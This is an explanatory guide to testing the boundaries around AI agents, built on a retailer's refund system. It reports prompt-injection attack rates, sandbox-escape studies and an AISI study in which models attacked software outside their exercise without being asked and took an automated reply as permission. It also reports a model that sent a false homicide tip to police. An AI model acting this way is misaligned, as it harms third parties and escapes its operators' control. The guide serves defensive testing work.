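The model submitted the tip on 18 July, and Anthropic found it 72 days later, on 28 September. Police say the company told them on 7 October, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators, which limited the damage long before Anthropic knew about it. When the company found the tip, it could only end the test process, notify the police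 and add a check to future tests.

Anthropic responded by ending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had previously done so only for cybersecurity and some other high-risk evaluations. It also dropped some public evaluations, moved others offline and restricted its web tools. In the disclosure, Anthropic announced no change to web access in its customer products.

New software to detect and block such actions now runs in most of Anthropic's evaluations and most internal use of its frontier models as agents. When the company tested it on the recorded cases, it blocked every one. This suggests that the software would block the same actions if an agent repeated them, but the result is weak evidence about new actions, because Anthropic already knew what the recorded cases looked like.

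Anthropic says the cut-off will last until it has confirmed that its security and monitoring reliably catch such behaviour. As of late November 2026, the company does not appear to have announced that live access has resumed.

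## Testing whether the boundaries hold

A replay of recorded incidents, like Anthropic's, covers only failures that somebody has already found. To look for others, the retailer can turn its design into claims that a test could prove false. These claims need to be more specific than "the payment system is secure." For example, a single refund paid without a permit would disprove the claim that "the provider never pays a refund without a permit."

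### Five claims and their tests

| Claim | Test | Evidence to keep | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund goes out without a permit | From inside Accounts' environment, attempt a refund by every listed route | The provider's record of payments, beside the list of permits issued | A payment with no matching permit |
| A permit does not work for a changed action | Take valid permits and change the amount, card, order or agent, one at a time | Both versions of each request, and the adapter's reason for refusing | A payment, or a refusal for an unrelated reason |
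| The gate refuses when the checker fails | Stop the checker, policy store and state database in turn, then slow each one past its time limit | The times of each outage, and the provider's record for the same period | A payment during the outage, or a backlog that goes out unchecked afterwards |
| No message travels outside the allowed graph | Give each agent's data a unique, harmless marker, and try to send it in the four forbidden directions | A search of every agent's inputs, memory and files for the markers | A marker in an agent that should not have received it |
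| Revoked access ends within 60 seconds | Revoke Accounts' token during a steady stream of test requests | The time of revocation, and the time of the last request the provider accepted | An accepted request after the 60 seconds |

The retailer should run these tests on a copy of the system, with invented customers and a test account at the payment provider. Ordinary scripts with the agent's permissions should make the attempts, because a model might refuse.

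Each test also needs a counterpart that should succeed. A gate that refuses everything, perhaps because of a mistyped policy filename, would pass the first three tests. The reason for a refusal matters too: the small model blocked 58 forbidden requests only because its answers were in the wrong format.

Wu and colleagues recommend starting with a valid case and changing one part at a time, so that the tester can tell which change caused a refusal. They also include harmless changes that the gate should accept, such as the same evidence in a different order. In their own work, they compared the checker with a second program that recalculated each decision. One program classified a request with an empty target as malformed, while the other classified it as going against the user's intent. Both programs used the same code to put requests into standard form, so the comparison could have missed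 a mistake in that code.

### Software that acts on an agent's output

Ziv Karliner, who runs the security company Pillar Security, argues in a commentary for SC Media that teams should test the whole system, not just the model. His company's researchers presented seven case studies of sandbox escapes in popular coding tools. In each, the boundary failed because trusted software outside the sandbox interacted with a restricted agent. Karliner sells security products, but his advice applies to the routes described earlier, such as a nightly program that pays every line of a spreadsheet.

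To test that route, the retailer could have Accounts add a line for one cent, payable to a test account, and check the next morning whether the cent has arrived. If it has, the system has paid without a permit, which no test of Accounts' own tools would have revealed. A tester could also leave a harmless script beside the report from reconcile.py and see whether anything runs it.

Karliner recommends testing what an agent can do when its task is blocked or a tool fails, and repeating the relevant tests after any material change to the models, tools, integrations or permissions.

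Testers also have to check the system as it was built. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy with help from a security company, and the NCSC helped review its design. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a router was nonetheless misconfigured, which let the models under test reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines in front of them. A reviewer with only the network diagram would not have found the mistake.

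### What a clean result can show

Suppose a tester sends Reader 300 varied hostile emails and none leads to an improper refund. If the trials are independent and the true failure rate is p, the chance of 300 clean results is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 1%, and smaller when p is higher, so about 1% is the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate. More generally, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean trials.

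| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day this permits, at 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

The retailer's true failure rate may be zero, but 300 trials can't rule out 100 failures a day. Ruling out more than one failure a year would take about 11 million clean trials. These statistics are therefore most useful for models and reviewers, which fail fairly often. An adapter that refuses an altered amount once will normally refuse it 300 times, so testers learn little by repeating that test and more by trying different fields and routes.

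Even the 1% bound holds only if the trials are independent and resemble what the system will face. If the 300 emails are variations on ten templates, and Reader treats all versions of a template alike, the tester has only ten trials and the bound rises to 26%. Failures in use can be correlated too. An email that works against one copy of Reader will probably work against the others, so the retailer might have no failures for months and then hundreds in an afternoon.

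An attacker also doesn't choose emails at random. If one phrasing in 1,000 works, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can use it in every later email.

A clean result can become outdated as models improve. In the Zero Energy test, the models had to take control of part of the network, starting from a machine with no login for it. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed. No security staff responded to the attack during the test, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.

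Time limits also matter. GPT-6 Astra took a median of 42.6 hours to succeed, at a cost of $429, so a tester who stopped after a day would have missed at least half of its successes. AISI has found more generally that raising the compute limit changes how capable agents appear. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

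### Repeated prompt-injection attempts

The Claude Opus 4.7 results mentioned at the start come from a benchmark by Gray Swan, an AI security company. Several Gray Swan tests cover other models. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives figures for an older model, and The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) covers a newer test with 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* gives the latest figures, from December 2026.

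| Model | Gray Swan test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Very strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Agent Red Teaming | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100, adapting each time |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Indirect injection, 28 scenarios | Not reported | 5.5% after 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Indirect injection, 28 scenarios | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |
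| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection, 28 scenarios | Not reported | 20.0% after 15 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December 2026 tracker | Not reported | 2.3% after 15 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | December 2026 tracker | Not reported | 94.3% after 15 |

Only results from the same test are comparable. Opus 5 did better than Opus 4.8 against the same attacks, but its 2.0% after 15 attempts can't be compared with Opus 4.7's 5 to 6% after 100.

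If attempts were independent, Opus 4.5's 4.7% attack success rate on a single attempt would have grown to 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100. The actual figures are lower, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Attacks on the easy ones succeed early, and most later attempts on the rest fail. A retailer whose system resembles an easy scenario is therefore at higher risk than the average rate indicates.

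The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios with Anthropic's safeguards on, while 3.7% succeeded without them. If the scenarios count as independent trials, the true failure rate with safeguards could still be as high as 2.3%. The safeguards clearly help, but calling the problem solved overstates the result.

An attack's route can matter more than the choice of model. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of attacks made directly in the chat but 3.77% of those hidden in emails, files and other content, about 75 times the rate. The second figure is the relevant one for Reader.

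Spreading an attack over a conversation can also make it more or less likely to succeed. In tests described in SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks*, 2.7% of single-prompt attacks succeeded against GPT-5.4, compared with 24.7% of attacks spread over a conversation. For Amazon's Nova Micro, the rate fell from 64.9% to 30.9%, so a retailer can't estimate one rate from the other.

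### A model's conduct and a boundary's strength

For an agent to escape, it has to attempt an escape and the boundary has to fail:

chance of escape = chance that the agent tries × chance that the boundary fails when it tries

AISI's best-known result of September 2026 concerns only the first factor. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) put OpenAI models in simulated hacking exercises. Each exercise had a defined target, a history of failed attempts and what looked like accidental internet access. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios, ran each five times, and recorded how often the model attacked software projects outside the exercise without being asked.

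Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol carried out a complete attack in 6.3% of runs and a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2%. GPT-5.5 never did, but it faced fewer scenarios.

These figures suggest that a boundary around GPT-6 Astra would have to withstand more escape attempts than one around GPT-5.6 Sol. If a sandbox failed in 1% of attempts, 10,000 runs like these would produce about 6 escapes with GPT-5.6 Sol and 29 with GPT-6 Astra. The figures do not measure the strength of any sandbox, because the test contained no real boundary to break. Other language models wrote the response to every command, and the researchers had switched off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks. The rates come from scenarios designed to tempt the model, so they do not apply to refunds.

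GPT-6 Astra may also have behaved differently because it suspected it was in a simulation. It sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking, but it also attacked targets it had described as probably real. In one case it judged a string to be fake because it miscounted the string's 64 characters as 63. The problem is growing. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as finding more signs that GPT-6.2 Astra recognises tests. Testing a firewall with ordinary scripts avoids the problem, because the firewall's response doesn't depend on what a model believes.

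Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios that had most often led to attacks and added one sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope. Complete attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Clear instructions are therefore worth writing, but they don't replace blocking the connection.

In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission in 82% of runs, and the harness always sent an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. In 44% of runs, the model treated this reply as permission. The retailer can test for the same mistake by having its harness send Accounts a routine "please continue" after a request for approval. The adapter should still refuse the refund, because the approvals system has no record of an approval.

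An earlier incident at AISI shows why escapes and harmful conduct need separate counts. Scientific American reports that in 122 runs with real internet access, agents took 19 actions outside the intended scope, including some aimed at real people. No agent broke out of its sandbox, because AISI had deliberately allowed the internet access, so counting only escapes would have missed all 19 actions.

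### Measuring what the controls cost

A gate that blocks every attack may also block so much legitimate work that the retailer switches it off. To measure how much legitimate work the controls block, the retailer can run the same legitimate tasks with and without them, using the same model and prompts.

| Cost | What to measure | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | The share of genuine tasks completed correctly | A closed case in which the customer got the wrong answer |
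| False refusals | The share of permitted actions that the gate blocks | Refusals that look correct only because nobody checked the request |
| Delay | The median and the slowest 5%, from proposal to effect | An average that hides long waits |
| Reviewer time | Minutes spent on each decision, including phone calls | A count of prompts, which says nothing about their difficulty |
| Computing overhead | Processor time, memory and model use per completed task | Savings that come only from tasks the gate stopped early |

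Suppose the retailer tries 200 genuine claims, and its agents complete 190 without the controls and 180 with them. The controls seem to lower the completion rate by five percentage points, but agents' results vary from run to run, so the retailer should compare the two results for each claim. If 12 claims succeeded only without the controls and two only with them, the controls probably did lower the rate, because a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about once in 77 tests if they made no difference.

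Average delay can mislead when a few actions need human approval. If 98% of actions take ten milliseconds and 2% wait half an hour for approval, the average delay is 36 seconds, which is far from the delay in either group.

Published figures are hard to compare because the conditions rarely match. Fatmi's gate took about 17 times as long per decision as the one by Hossain and colleagues, but it also put each request into standard form, and the two ran on different machines. The CaMeL and FIDES results come from different models. The FIDES figures with and without policy checks can be compared fairly because they use the same model and tasks. Anthropic's 84% reduction in permission prompts does mean fewer interruptions, but review time may have fallen by less because the remaining prompts may take longer to judge.

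### What formal verification can cover

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, often checked by a computer, to cover every case in a model of a system. The retailer's decision function is a good candidate because it contains no language model and its inputs have fixed fields. A proof could show that it never permits a refund larger than the order. Wu and colleagues note that Cedar, one of the policy engines mentioned earlier, has a formal model precise enough for this kind of analysis.

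A verification tool could also check the life cycle of a permit, which starts as issued and ends as used, expired or revoked. The tool could explore every possible order of events in a model of the permit system, while tests with simultaneous requests, like those by Wu and colleagues, cover only the timings that happen to occur.

Such a proof applies to the running software only if the software matches the model, and only to the policy version the proof covers. It also does not establish the assumptions behind every permit, such as that the evidence is true and that every route has a gate.

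Verification can still save the retailer a lot of testing. Once the refund limit has been proven, a tester no longer needs to try thousands of amounts and can instead search for stray keys and check what the adapter sends.

Nobody has a comparable proof for Reader, partly because "recognises a genuine claim" has no mathematical definition to prove.

### Judging a claim that no agent has escaped

CrowdStrike's claim that none of its attacking agents has escaped is in some ways stronger than it sounds, because the company counts data theft, stolen credentials, destructive commands and runaway spending as escapes, as well as breaking out of a virtual machine. It also discloses that its command filter matches known patterns, so a new kind of command could get past it, and that a route nobody anticipated would bypass both the filter and the tool-call gate. The company relies on its other layers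 to contain what gets through.

But CrowdStrike does not say how many runs the claim covers, and it acknowledges that some layers may be inactive in a given experiment. Its checklist calls the design "independently testable" and cites an automated regression suite, a set of tests that engineers rerun after changes. That is not evidence that anyone outside the company has tested it. An outsider would need to know:

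- How many runs there were, how long they lasted and how much the tasks differed. Thirty clean runs and 30,000 support very different conclusions.
- Which models the company used, and whether they had instructions to escape. An agent that never tries says little about the boundary.
- Which layers were active in each run.
- How often one layer failed and another stopped the agent.
- How the company would have noticed an escape, and whether it staged harmless ones to check.

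"None has escaped" can only mean that nobody has detected an escape. AISI qualifies a similar claim of its own, saying that to the best of its knowledge no model has cheated undetected in its published tests. Anthropic missed its January incident in an earlier review and found it only in August.

Multiple layers also provide less protection if they can fail together. If each of four layers had a 10% chance of failing independently, all four would fail one time in 10,000. If there were also a 1% chance that one configuration mistake would open all four, the overall risk would be about 1%, roughly 100 times as high. CrowdStrike says its layers fail independently, but an outsider would need the configuration and test records to check this.

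Independent testers have found problems that a company's own staff missed. In 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). At first CAISI thought the product's other protections made the vulnerabilities useless to an attacker. It then combined them with an attack that hijacks the agent, and this worked about half the time. A team that tested the conventional software and the model separately could have missed the combined attack. Outsiders also reported the flaw that let Claude Cowork upload files to an attacker's account.

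An independent test can still be flawed, as AISI's misconfigured router shows. Outside testers may also have commercial ties. Gray Swan says it pays for its public assessments and controls their conclusions, but it developed 12 of its new tests with Nvidia, whose models it also rates. Nvidia's Nemotron had the worst prompt-injection result, so there is no obvious sign of favouritism.

A useful outside test also requires access. CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team understand the design before attacking the released product. The retailer could give a hired tester a copy of the refund system, the list of routes and the adapter's code. It could also agree in advance that the tester may report failures to the payment provider. If the retailer can't afford an outside tester, an engineer who did not build the gate should at least choose the tests.
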